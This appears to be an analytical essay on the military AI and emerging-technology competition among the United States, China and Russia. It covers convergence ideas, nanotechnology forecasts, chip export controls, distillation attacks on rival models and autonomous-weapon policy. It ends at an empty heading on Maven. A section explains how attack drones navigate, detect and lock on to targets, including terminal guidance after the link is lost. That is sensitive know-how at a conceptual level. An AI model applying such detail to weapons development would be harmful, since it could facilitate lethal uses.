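# Military AI and Convergence Technologies as an Arms Race between the United States, China and Russia

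## The three powers, the four technologies and how they came to be discussed together

The United States, China and Russia are each developing artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and each is looking for military uses of them. Many scholars and officials warn that rivalry between the three states draws these technologies into military use and makes developers and armed forces less cautious, because time spent on testing seems to give rivals an advantage. They warn that inadequately tested weapons that act faster than people can follow cause accidents and, in a crisis, can turn a small clash into a large war, possibly a nuclear one.

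Klare (2020) set out much of this chain in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, written for the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours treaty limits on weapons. Klare wrote that all three governments believe they are competing for military advantage at a time when war among them is possible. Their official papers support this view. In its 2018 defence strategy, the Pentagon called the drive for new technology relentless. In a white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government blamed the United States for intensifying the competition and concluded that China had to work harder to modernise its forces. Klare found similar claims in Russian doctrine. However, governments write such papers partly to win money for their armed forces, so the papers are better evidence of how each state justifies its programmes than of why it began them.

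Klare also wrote much more about speed, and about strikes that an enemy might misread, than about whether competitors skimp on testing. The link between competition and poor testing needs separate evidence, because a state that arms against a rival can still test its weapons thoroughly, and carelessness among engineers can have other causes.

### Four technologies, dual use and deterrence

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives a working definition of artificial intelligence as the use of computers to simulate human behaviour that requires intelligence. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, but most current ones learn from examples. Engineers feed images or text into a large network of simple numerical units and adjust the connections until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so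 it is hard to predict how such a system will behave in conditions the examples did not cover. A language model is a system of this kind that has learned to predict text, and it can answer questions, summarise reports and write software. An agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that can operate other software and carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

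Horowitz compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, arguing that it is an enabling technology rather than a weapon in itself. It can steer a drone, pick out vehicles in hours of video, or help a headquarters forecast what an enemy will do. AI is much harder for inspectors to count than missiles because it is software inside other equipment. Horowitz had narrow systems in mind, such as AlphaGo, which could only play the board game Go. The comparison with electricity better suits the language models of 2026, which handle many kinds of task.

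Robotics is the building of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. A robot does not need AI, since a person can steer it remotely, as pilots do with many military drones. Horowitz distinguished three terms that writers often confuse. An automatic device, such as a mine with a tripwire, responds mechanically to one trigger. An automated system follows several steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An autonomous system has a goal and can choose, within limits, how to reach it. An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it.

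Nanotechnology deals with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. Ilha, Grande and Freitas (2026), in *A Convergência NBIC*, give the example of the fatty particles that protect the genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines and help it enter human cells. The military applications they describe are mostly improvements to materials and parts, such as light materials for drones and very fast missiles that withstand great heat and pressure. The word has also referred to "assemblers", which the engineer Eric Drexler imagined in the 1980s as tiny machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Nobody has built an assembler, but much of the early alarm about nanotechnology concerned them.

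Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. Biologists can now read DNA, edit it and make new stretches of it to order. "Biotechnology" is a broader term for any industrial or medical use of living things. The military fear is that someone could make a disease more contagious or deadly. Armed forces also have defensive reasons to work in this field, because they need vaccines, treatments and detectors.

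Such work is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment serves both civilian and military ends, or both defence and attack. In Horowitz's example from AI, software that labels holiday photographs performs essentially the same task as the software in Project Maven, an American military programme for analysing drone video. Dual use makes it hard for one state to judge what another is doing, because a laboratory or data centre may look the same whatever its owner intends.

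Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making it likely to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, this depends on each side believing that the other could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Klare feared that swarms of autonomous weapons might one day hunt down those submarines and launchers. A non-nuclear technology can therefore make a nuclear power doubt whether its deterrent would survive.

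### From Joy's essay to the plans of 2017

The habit of treating these technologies as one subject owes much to an essay that Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* dealt with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy shortened to GNR. Joy (2000) wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials, closely guarded information and large installations. He thought that GNR would require only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. In his view, the three fields had self-replication in common. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe, an assembler or a sufficiently capable robot could make more of itself.

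Joy called an arms race over GNR perhaps the greatest risk, because such races are very hard to end once they begin. But he thought the technologies were driven by habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know, rather than by military rivalry. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, while GNR came almost entirely from companies seeking profit. Joy also stressed that his own time had no implacable enemy, unlike that of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb.

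The American atomic bomb project began from fear that Germany would build one first, but it continued after Germany surrendered. Joy blamed momentum, since the first test was close and hardly anyone wanted to stop. If he was right, a country can start building a weapon because of a race and finish it for reasons that have little to do with the race, so removing a rival would not be enough to restore caution.

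Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning giving up research into anything too dangerous to have. He was encouraged by the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he told it, the decision rested on sound self-interest, because such weapons took great effort to invent but little to copy, so inventing them would arm America's enemies. He admitted that verification, or checking that parties keep to an agreement, would be much harder for GNR than for nuclear weapons, because GNR has no clean division between commercial and military work and companies would resist inspectors.

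American science officials had meanwhile grouped much the same fields together for a more hopeful purpose. In December 2001 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, held a workshop on technologies that might improve human performance. Ilha and colleagues credit the workshop's 2002 report with coining the term "NBIC convergence", for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Roco was also the architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme whose stated aims included keeping the United States competitive and militarily superior. The idea that advances in these fields would feed one another had official backing and a strategic argument behind it before anyone had shown that it was true. Ilha and colleagues trace the idea back to the Second World War,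 when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to improve the aim of anti-aircraft guns by treating the enemy pilot and his aircraft as a single system.

Robotics became central again in 2014. On 15 November of that year Chuck Hagel, then the American defence secretary, announced a search for new technologies, commonly known as the "third offset strategy" (FitzGerald and Brimley, *Press Note*, 2014). In Pentagon usage, an offset uses superior technology in one area to make up for an opponent's strength in another. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it turned to guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. The trade publication Breaking Defense (2014) reported that the third strategy aimed to preserve American military supremacy for another twenty years against challenges from Russia and China.

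*Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (American Institute of Physics, 2014) lists the fields that Hagel singled out: robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3D printing. The list included neither genetic engineering nor the words "artificial intelligence". Hagel also conceded that many, if not most, of the technologies he wanted were no longer controlled by the Pentagon or its traditional contractors. The department could not direct their development as it once had, and it would have to ask private firms and universities for proposals.

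China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. The English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is often cited in arguments about an AI race. The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and notes that the major developed countries already treat it as a matter of national security. It sets goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. A short passage calls for technology to move in both directions between civilian and military users, and for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

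Most of the plan concerns other subjects, including farming, courts, hospitals, traffic and care for the elderly. It lists China's weaknesses, including in high-end chips, and tells officials to minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The plan is good evidence that Chinese leaders were watching their rivals and wanted military benefits from AI, but weak evidence that military competition was their main motive. Its statements on safety cannot show how much care anyone took afterwards.

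Six weeks later, on 1 September 2017, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said of AI what became the most quoted sentence in the debate: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, was one of many journalists to build a story on it. Putin was talking to pupils in Yaroslavl, in a televised lesson for the first day of the school year. GantNews reported that he went on to say that nobody should hold a monopoly in AI, and that Russia, if it led, would share its technology as it shared nuclear technology. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) records his opening remarks, in which he told the pupils that some countries, which he called competitors and not enemies, had larger populations and better technology, and that Russia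 needed a leap forward to keep its sovereignty.

Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side would have to surrender once the enemy destroyed its drones, according to SBS's *Putin* (2017), a wire report. Drones have since proved important in the war in Ukraine, though infantry and artillery have gone on fighting alongside them. The prediction is a weak guide to policy, because he made it in a talk to schoolchildren and it committed no money and created no programme.

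### How the three differ in 2026

The United States relies on private companies. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are commercial products, and the armed forces obtain them largely by contract, a dependence that Hagel described in 2014. Whether this helps the United States depends on how easily other countries can acquire military AI, a question Horowitz left open. If military AI stays close to civilian AI, other countries can acquire it quickly and the advantage of being first will be short. If the most useful military systems need specialised defence research, or computing power that only the richest can afford, early leaders may keep their lead. Much of the argument over whether the race is worth winning depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

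Horowitz added that, under either condition, a country with the best technology can still fall behind if others use it better. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies realized that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield, and they overtook the British and changed naval warfare.

China combines industrial scale with state direction of civilian firms. Its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, and its policy of military-civil fusion aims to move technology, people and facilities back and forth between the civilian economy and the armed forces. *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (Raska, 2020), which uses the older name "civil-military integration", traces the approach to a 2003 slogan about locating military potential in civilian capabilities.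 Xi Jinping, China's leader, made it a national strategy in 2016, and a central commission to promote it followed in 2017.

Raska's account suggests that, at least up to 2020, fusion was a more mixed picture than American officials imply when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that no Chinese technology company is purely civilian. China adopted the policy partly because its arms industry worked badly. State conglomerates faced no real competition at home, suffered from corruption and poor quality control, and lagged behind Western makers in engines and electronics. Hagel shared the aim of bringing civilian invention into the armed forces. The two countries differ more in their means, since an American company can turn down a defence contract far more easily than a Chinese one can resist the Communist Party.

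Russia lacks AI companies comparable to America's and a manufacturing base comparable to China's. Raska counted it as a rival "to a lesser degree", and Ilha and colleagues treat the United States and China as the main contenders. They add that Russian planners, with fewer ethical restrictions and less openness than in Europe, extended the NBIC idea to the social sciences and took an interest in soldiers who might control equipment through nerve signals. Their only source for this dates from 2019, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed Russia's priorities. Since the invasion, Russian forces have modified drones and jamming equipment as Ukrainian methods change, often using imported civilian parts, while sanctions limit their access to advanced chips and machine tools.

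Russia also holds one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, far bigger than China's. Even if it trails badly in AI, it is therefore still one of the states whose fears matter most in a crisis. A government that doubts its conventional forces has more reason to rely on nuclear deterrence and to react sharply to anything that seems to threaten that deterrent.

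## What convergence means, and what became of the nanotechnology forecasts

Writers use "convergence" to mean at least three things when they discuss AI, robotics, nanotechnology and genetic engineering together. Some mean only that the fields share tools, since chemists, biologists and chip engineers now study structures of similar size and all rely on software. Others mean that combining the fields produces weapons that no single field could. The boldest claim is that progress in one field speeds up progress in the rest.

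Military rivals have a much stronger reason to race if the fields speed each other up, because a lead in one may then spread to the others. If the fields only share tools, a state that falls behind in one can still buy or copy what it lacks.

Ilha and colleagues set fairly modest conditions for convergence. Technologies must operate together on one platform, which requires parts of compatible size, a common way of passing signals, and engineers who understand how the parts interact. Their example is the biosensor, in which a biological component detects a substance and electronics process the result. The most common biosensors measure blood sugar, so technologies can converge in this sense without affecting the balance of power.

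In *Convergent Technologies and Future Strategic Security Threats*, McCreight (2013) expected each field to mature separately and then blend with the others into "metatechnologies", dual-use products that could upset the global balance of power at least as much as aircraft or the atomic bomb had. In his extreme examples, robotics and cybernetics might produce fighters whom conventional weapons could not stop, and neuroscience, nanoscience and genomics might together produce airborne devices small enough to enter people's brains and direct their thoughts. He estimated that major elements of this blending would happen by 2023.

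Nothing like the brain-entering devices exists in 2026. McCreight's defence was that few researchers called such devices impossible, and that unlikely but catastrophic threats still deserve attention. That is a fair reason to keep watch, but it applies equally to many other imaginable weapons, so a defence ministry cannot use it to choose among them.

Giordano (2025), in *Convergent Critical Technologies Part 1*, made a narrower argument about six fields that the Pentagon had designated as critical: applied AI, biomanufacturing, supplying forces under attack, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy (lasers and microwaves), and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Writing for the National Defense University, which trains senior American officers, he argued that the real military value of these technologies lies in using them together, with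 AI connecting them. In his main scenario, quantum sensors detect signs that an enemy is preparing its strategic forces. AI combines those readings with other intelligence and chooses targets, hypersonic missiles strike them, and directed-energy weapons protect American bases from retaliation.

This version needs only existing kinds of equipment that pass data to one another. Giordano wrote that engineers are already building prototypes of such links, though he named no programme. Rivals might take the idea seriously because his scenario involves a fast strike on strategic forces, which is what every nuclear power fears most.

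### Chips, biology and small flying machines

The best evidence that one field can speed up another comes from chipmaking. Training a large AI system takes an enormous number of calculations. The number a chip can perform for a given price and amount of electricity depends heavily on the size of its transistors, the switches that perform them. Manufacturers use light to print transistors on silicon, a process called lithography. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005) put the size of a transistor in a modern chip at about 100 nanometres and predicted that lithography would run into problems as the parts shrank further. Shrinking them did become difficult and very expensive, but manufacturers continued, and today's AI systems run on the resulting chips.

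AI has helped chipmaking in return. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Aidan Powers-Riggs reported that demand for AI chips had brought record revenues to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. That revenue helps pay for the next generation of factories. Here the two fields speed each other up, though partly through money rather than science.

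The relationship is more one-sided in biology, because AI can speed up biological research but biology has so far done much less to speed up AI. AI systems can find patterns in biological data and suggest designs, which laboratory workers then make and test. This can speed up at least the searching and designing, though growing cells and running trials still take time. Giordano counts AI-assisted synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for particular functions, among the links that engineers are now prototyping.

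Very small flying robots are a test of whether the fields combine into new weapons. Altmann thought that nanotechnology might shrink robots to less than a millimetre, some wholly artificial and others built on living insects, and he expected the first small ones between about 2010 and 2025. He also warned that they might be too weak, because tiny machines have little room for energy, communications or cargo. If engineers halve every dimension of a flying machine, its battery has an eighth of the volume and stores about an eighth of the energy.

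The small flying weapons that armies did acquire are larger and cruder. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, describes the Switchblade, an American drone about 60 centimetres long that its operator steers into a target. The United States had sent more than 4,000 to Afghanistan since 2011, at about $15,000 each. Hammes also describes a drone that a University of Virginia team 3D-printed in a day in 2014. It used an Android phone for guidance, cost $800 and could fly about 30 miles. Some armies use palm-sized helicopters, such as the Norwegian-made Black Hornet, for scouting rather than attack.

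Technologies did combine into new weapons, but the components were mostly phone chips, cameras, batteries and software from the consumer market. The only nanotechnology in most of these weapons is in the chips.

### Molecular manufacturing and the race that never began

Drexler proposed the assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Altmann describes it as a programmable machine the size of a large molecule that would take building blocks from a surrounding supply, move each to an exact position and bond it there. Living cells do something loosely similar when they read genetic instructions and join amino acids into proteins. The first assemblers would copy themselves, the copies would do the same, and after enough rounds they would all switch to making the intended product. Manufacturing would then need hardly any human work.

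Drexler later told Open Philanthropy (2015), an American grant-making organisation, that his technical book *Nanosystems* had made a more conservative case, for manufacturing systems that would work with fewer raw materials and have fewer uses. He added that he had never claimed assemblers could be universal in the strongest sense.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". He argued that a molecular hand, being made of atoms itself, would be too bulky and too sticky to place other atoms one at a time. Drexler and his colleagues published rebuttals, and a direct exchange between Drexler and Smalley in 2003 settled little. Altmann knew of no refereed paper that criticised the basic concept. He thought assemblers should be taken seriously as possible in principle, though his 2005 report lacked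 the space to discuss them further.

Others were much more confident. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and perhaps within ten years. The ten years ended in 2013, and the three decades will end in 2033, less than seven years from now.

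Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, made the most careful argument about how assemblers would affect military rivalry. He borrowed two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a state gains a lot by surging ahead, and stable if its rival can match the effort. A crisis is unstable if a state gains by moving first.

Gubrud's case for an unstable arms race rests on exponential growth. He assumed that an assembler could copy itself in fifteen minutes, so a stock of assemblers would double in that time. A state that started fifteen minutes late would have half as many as its rival, and one that started an hour late would have a sixteenth. The gap would close once the leader ran short of raw material or energy, possibly within hours. The leader would therefore have a brief period of overwhelming superiority and a strong temptation to use it. Waiting would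 be too dangerous for either side, even if both would rather not arm.

In his argument about crises, huge numbers of small weapons from both sides would mingle in the oceans and in orbit. As the numbers grew, each weapon would be closer to an enemy and have less time to react. A side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before any order to hit back arrived, because orders cannot travel faster than light. Missile submarines would have nowhere left to hide, and a state that lagged in the technology might enlarge its nuclear arsenal to compensate.

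Gubrud did not think that such a race had begun. Nobody was close to an assembler in 1997, and he expected governments to start competing only when success looked about five years away. He named the United States, Japan and Europe as the likely leaders, with Russia and China among those who would join. *Policy and Prospects*, from the Foresight Institute, which promoted Drexler's ideas, outlined much the same scenario, with Japan ahead, Europe second and the United States catching up. In both forecasts, Japan and Europe were the main rivals to the United States, a position China now holds.

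Gubrud applied this reasoning not only to assemblers but to any military production that advanced AI could run without people, so it may matter again if factories ever reach that point. But the danger of falling behind depends on how quickly output doubles. If a drone industry doubles its output every year, a month's delay leaves a state only about 6 per cent behind, which is too small a gap to justify panic.

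### What Altmann expected and what arrived

Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund, asked what armed forces might do with the nanotechnology that laboratories already had or could plausibly develop. His 2005 report condenses his book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006). He found that between a quarter and a third of US federal money for nanotechnology went to the Defense Department, which received $243 million in 2003. He found no reliable information on military work in Russia or China. His guesses of about $2 million a year for Russia and $1 million for China are very weak evidence, because he assumed that nanotechnology took the same share of military research there as in Britain and France.

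Even so, American spending was probably four to ten times that of the rest of the world combined. Altmann concluded that the United States was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself". If he was right, the largest military nanotechnology programme of its time grew without much pressure from any military rival. The pressure was commercial instead, since the wider American initiative began partly because officials thought the country was lagging behind Europe and Japan.

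His forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

| Use | When Altmann expected it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, faster electronics | In stages from 2005 to 2025 | Arrived, and the basis of current AI |
| Sensors and protection against chemical and biological agents | By 2015 | Part of military programmes |
| Better explosives and propellants | By 2015 | Arrived, but the size of the gain is doubtful |
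| Stronger, lighter materials | 2010 to 2025 | Arrived in part; the best are still costly |
| Small, cheap satellites | 2010 to 2025 | In wide use |
| Scattered battlefield sensors under a millimetre across | 2010 to 2015 | Not known to be in service |
| Firearms and ammunition without metal, made of nanofibres | 2010 to 2015 | Not known to be in service |
| Insects or rats under electronic control | 2010 to 2025 | Experiments |
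| Implants that speed up a soldier's reactions | 2010 to 2025, or unclear | Brain implants remain medical |

Most of the nanotechnology forecasts that came true involved improvements to existing products, which civilian customers often wanted too. Altmann had predicted that civilian research would lead wherever there was a mass market. The unfulfilled forecasts mostly involved tiny devices that had to carry their own power and radio, or products with almost no buyers outside the armed forces.

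Accounts of what nanotechnology could do for explosives differ widely. Altmann expected only a modest gain, from mixing fuel and oxidiser more finely, while Hammes cited open reports of explosives with ten times the power of conventional ones. Finer particles burn faster and more completely but add no chemical energy, so a tenfold gain is more plausible in the rate of burning than in the size of the blast from the same weight. Hammes was also hopeful about coatings that make vehicles harder to detect and fabrics that change to match their surroundings. These would be useful to an army but would not overturn the balance of power. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, judged the whole field similarly, writing that the new class of weapons enthusiasts predicted "remains to be realized".

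Altmann proposed limits in seven areas before the weapons existed. They included bans on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres, firearms without metal, space weapons and, ideally, all uncrewed armed vehicles. He also wanted a ten-year halt to body implants with no medical purpose, and a ban on nearly all mobile machines below a size limit of 20 to 50 centimetres. He chose size as the test because an inspector can measure a machine but cannot easily establish what its software does. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) had earlier proposed an "Inner Space Treaty" modelled on the Outer Space Treaty, but Altmann found the idea unconvincing.

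States have adopted none of Altmann's new bans. The size limit would have been easy to check, but he underestimated civilian demand for small flying machines. He thought that very few civilian uses needed a robot so small and that toy makers would not object much. Within about ten years, small camera drones had become a large consumer business. Many of the quadcopters that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers now fly into vehicles are about a third of a metre across, so a limit at the upper end of his range would have covered them too.

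Nanotechnology is no longer listed among the top priorities of American military research. In 1996 the Pentagon named nanoscience as one of six strategic research areas. The six critical areas that Giordano discussed in 2025 do not include it, although it is relevant to the heat-resistant materials needed for hypersonic missiles and the very fine fabrication needed for quantum sensors. Ilha and colleagues report that military programmes now use nanotechnology in communications, electronics, and defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, but they give no budgets.

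They write that China already leads in the volume of high-impact research in several areas of nanotechnology and advanced materials. Its weakness is in manufacturing, and it wants to rely less on Western technology so that sanctions cannot disrupt its critical infrastructure. Altmann thought Russia could put nanotechnology to military use if it made this a priority, but Ilha and colleagues think its recent geopolitical situation holds it back.

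### Why chips became the contested part

Assemblers would have made production cheap and widespread, whereas advanced chipmaking has become extremely expensive and is concentrated in very few places. TSMC makes most of the best chips in Taiwan, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the most advanced lithography machines. Joy had feared technologies that, unlike nuclear weapons, needed only knowledge. Chips turned out to be more like nuclear weapons because making them takes more than knowledge, so governments can hope to control them.

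In October 2022, the United States introduced broad export controls that keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has revised the controls several times. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published in May 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains that the controls are meant to limit China's computing power so that it is less able to train the strongest AI systems by itself.

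Chinese developers can partly get around this through distillation, which means training their own systems on the answers of a rival's system. Three large American developers have reported distillation attacks, and the American government has accused China of conducting them. CSIS estimates that the strongest American models lead China's by months rather than years.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposes the controls because he thinks they shut American firms out of a huge market and push China to make its own chips sooner. In December 2025 President Trump moved some way towards his position by signalling that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not one of its best. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly issued licences to some Chinese firms, but no H200s were reported to have reached China, because the Communist Party was restricting purchases.

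Lizzi Lee, another member of the DigiChina forum, described a dispute inside the Chinese government. AI companies want the chips because they are short of computing power and, for some work, have no real domestic substitute. Security officials will accept American chips only as a stopgap because they fear that buying them would deepen China's dependence and slow its own industry. Powers-Riggs added that the H200 would tie China to supply chains that run through Taiwan, which Beijing may find harder to accept than dependence on Nvidia.

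These events support part of Huang's case, since Chinese officials are putting self-reliance ahead of the extra computing power, but they do not show that the controls caused this choice. China's 2017 AI plan already listed high-end chips as a weakness to overcome, five years before the broad controls began.

In October 2026 China proposed new export controls of its own. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from the ministries of commerce and of science and technology, lists 40 proposed additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries asked for comments by 15 November. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they sell or license any of the listed technology abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The draft exempts technology that is already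 public through open-source releases or academic papers.

According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would apply to AI agents designed for national defence and to the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The restrictions would include the design of advanced AI chips with 2.5D or 3D structures.

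*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft could also restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. At least two Chinese models are already larger than that. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the rules would cover running a restricted model abroad but not accessing it through a programming interface, so foreign customers could still use such a model over the internet while the company kept it in China.

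The commerce ministry cited national security, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control as its reasons, and denied targeting any particular country. The list also suggests commercial motives, since almost a third of it concerns solar power, an industry in which China leads the world and has profits to protect. The ban on defence agents is the item most clearly about military rivalry.

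The United States had already tried something similar with American models. In June 2026, Chan reports, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful AI systems, and later lifted the restriction. Both governments have thus begun trying to keep finished AI systems, and not only chips, from each other.

### Is convergence only a funding label?

A simpler explanation for why officials have talked about convergence for twenty-five years is that the word helps to raise money. An agency that funds research coined the term "NBIC", and McCreight himself wrote that research-policy actors, foundation funding and experts were driving the discussion. The categories are also loosely defined. Open Philanthropy noted that the official American definition of nanotechnology includes carbon nanotubes and certain microscopes, which have little in common with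 Drexler's programmable factories.

Budget figures also depend on how broadly nanotechnology is defined. The American nanotechnology initiative attributed about $101 million to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, for 2003. Altmann reviewed DARPA's programmes and counted $468 million in those that dealt with nanotechnology in a narrow sense and another $547 million in those with a looser connection, though he warned that his sorting was somewhat arbitrary. The list of converging fields has changed too. Of the Pentagon's six areas in 2025, only AI and biomanufacturing clearly match the NBIC fields of 2001.

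Giordano's argument contains the best reply. If the value lies in joining particular systems, engineers can test whether the parts of each combination work better together than apart, whatever officials call the result. The combination of chips and AI passes that test. Both governments have also been willing to harm their own companies to act on it, which they would not do for a label alone. Washington has cost Nvidia sales, and Beijing has left Chinese companies short of computing power.

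The reply works for pairs of technologies but gets weaker as more are linked together. Gubrud complained in 1997 that Pentagon planners imagined weapons that "will work without a hitch" against an enemy who behaves as expected. Giordano's scenario has the same fault, because it needs sensors, software, missiles and lasers to work in sequence without the other side breaking the links between them.

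## AI and robots in the three armed forces

No armed force is known to have anything like the chain of quantum sensors, hypersonic missiles and lasers that Giordano described. Most military AI in 2026 instead steers cheap drones through the last few hundred metres of an attack, sorts images and reports for the people who choose targets, or drafts documents. News about "military AI" often fails to distinguish between these uses, although a mistake in an attack can kill the wrong people, which is far more serious than an error in a memo.

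### Weapons, targeting software and office tools

A person controls a remotely piloted weapon until it strikes, usually while watching video from its camera. Most small attack drones in Ukraine work this way. Autonomous weapons pick their own targets. American policy also recognises an intermediate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which may steer itself but attacks only the individual target or "specific target group" that a person selected.

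A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, but a person decides and the system itself does not fire weapons. General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT are usually further from combat, since staff use them to summarise, translate and write. How close a model is to combat depends on its use, because the same software can edit a job advertisement or summarise intelligence about a target.

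The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also hard to draw in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, nobody can be sure that it is attacking the tanks the commander approved. The Pentagon's examples of a target group, such as a "particular formation of enemy tanks", suggest that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad, but its policy does not specify how narrow a group must be.

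That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the circumstances. Tan knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, nor of any official statement that it had not. For defense, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since about 1980. It can fire at incoming missiles without a separate human command for each one, because a crew would have only seconds to react.

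### An attack drone from launch to impact

The Russian V2U, one of Tan's cases, is a small winged drone that carries an explosive charge into its target. Ukraine's military intelligence service described it in June 2025 after examining wrecks. Investigators can identify parts from a wreck with some confidence, but they have to infer much of what the software did in flight.

People have the most control over a drone before launch. The crew chooses the route or search area, loads pictures of the ground into its memory and sets the kinds of object it should look for. Anyone in the chain of command can still cancel the flight without loss.

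The drone must then find its way, but satellite navigation signals are faint when they reach the ground, and a modest transmitter near the front can drown them out. Motion sensors let the drone estimate its position from its turns and accelerations, but small errors add up over the flight. Software can correct them by comparing the camera's view of roads, tree lines and buildings with the stored pictures to work out the drone's position. The Ukrainian investigators thought the V2U navigated this way because they found only one satellite module on board. The method works less well over snow or bare fields, which have few features to match. As long as a radio or mobile phone link lasts, an operator can redirect the drone or call off the attack.

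Next, to detect targets, a neural network draws a box around anything in the video that resembles the targets in its training examples and gives each box a confidence score. Engineers choose the score at which the software treats an object as a target. Lowering that score makes the drone miss fewer tanks but attack more tractors.

When targets are rare, most of the objects that even an accurate detector identifies as targets can be something else. If a drone examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are tanks, and its software recognises 90 per cent of the tanks and mistakes only 1 per cent of the other objects for tanks, it will mark 9 real tanks and about 10 other objects. An operator who sees the video can reject the false ones, but only while the link to the drone works.

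The drone next selects one target from those detected, and how it does so determines which type of weapon it is. In many designs, the operator taps a vehicle on a screen and the software locks on to it. In others, the software selects the target by a rule, such as the highest score or the most valuable class of vehicle. According to the Ukrainian account, the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

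A drone's radio link to its operator is most likely to fail on the final approach, because the drone drops behind hills and trees that block the signal and the target may carry a jammer. An ordinary piloted drone usually misses once its operator loses the picture. A drone with terminal guidance continues towards the target without the operator. Many times a second, its software measures how far the target has drifted from the centre of the image and adjusts the controls to bring it back. If an ambulance stops beside the target after the link has failed, nobody can call off the drone.

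Designers decide long in advance what a drone does when it loses its link. They can make it crash harmlessly, circle and wait, continue to the target it has locked on to, or look for a new one. The Department of Defense's 2012 rule forbade the last option for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. Its 2023 replacement, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires a weapon that cannot keep within its set limits to end the attack or request further input from its operator. A jammed drone cannot contact its operator, so under this rule it would have to end the attack.

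Militaries can counter drone jamming with optical fibre instead of AI-based autonomy. From 2024, Russian units made wide use of drones that unwind a hair-thin fibre as they fly. The fibre carries video and commands that radio jammers cannot disrupt, so a person can steer the drone until impact. However, the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag.

### How Maven turns images into targets

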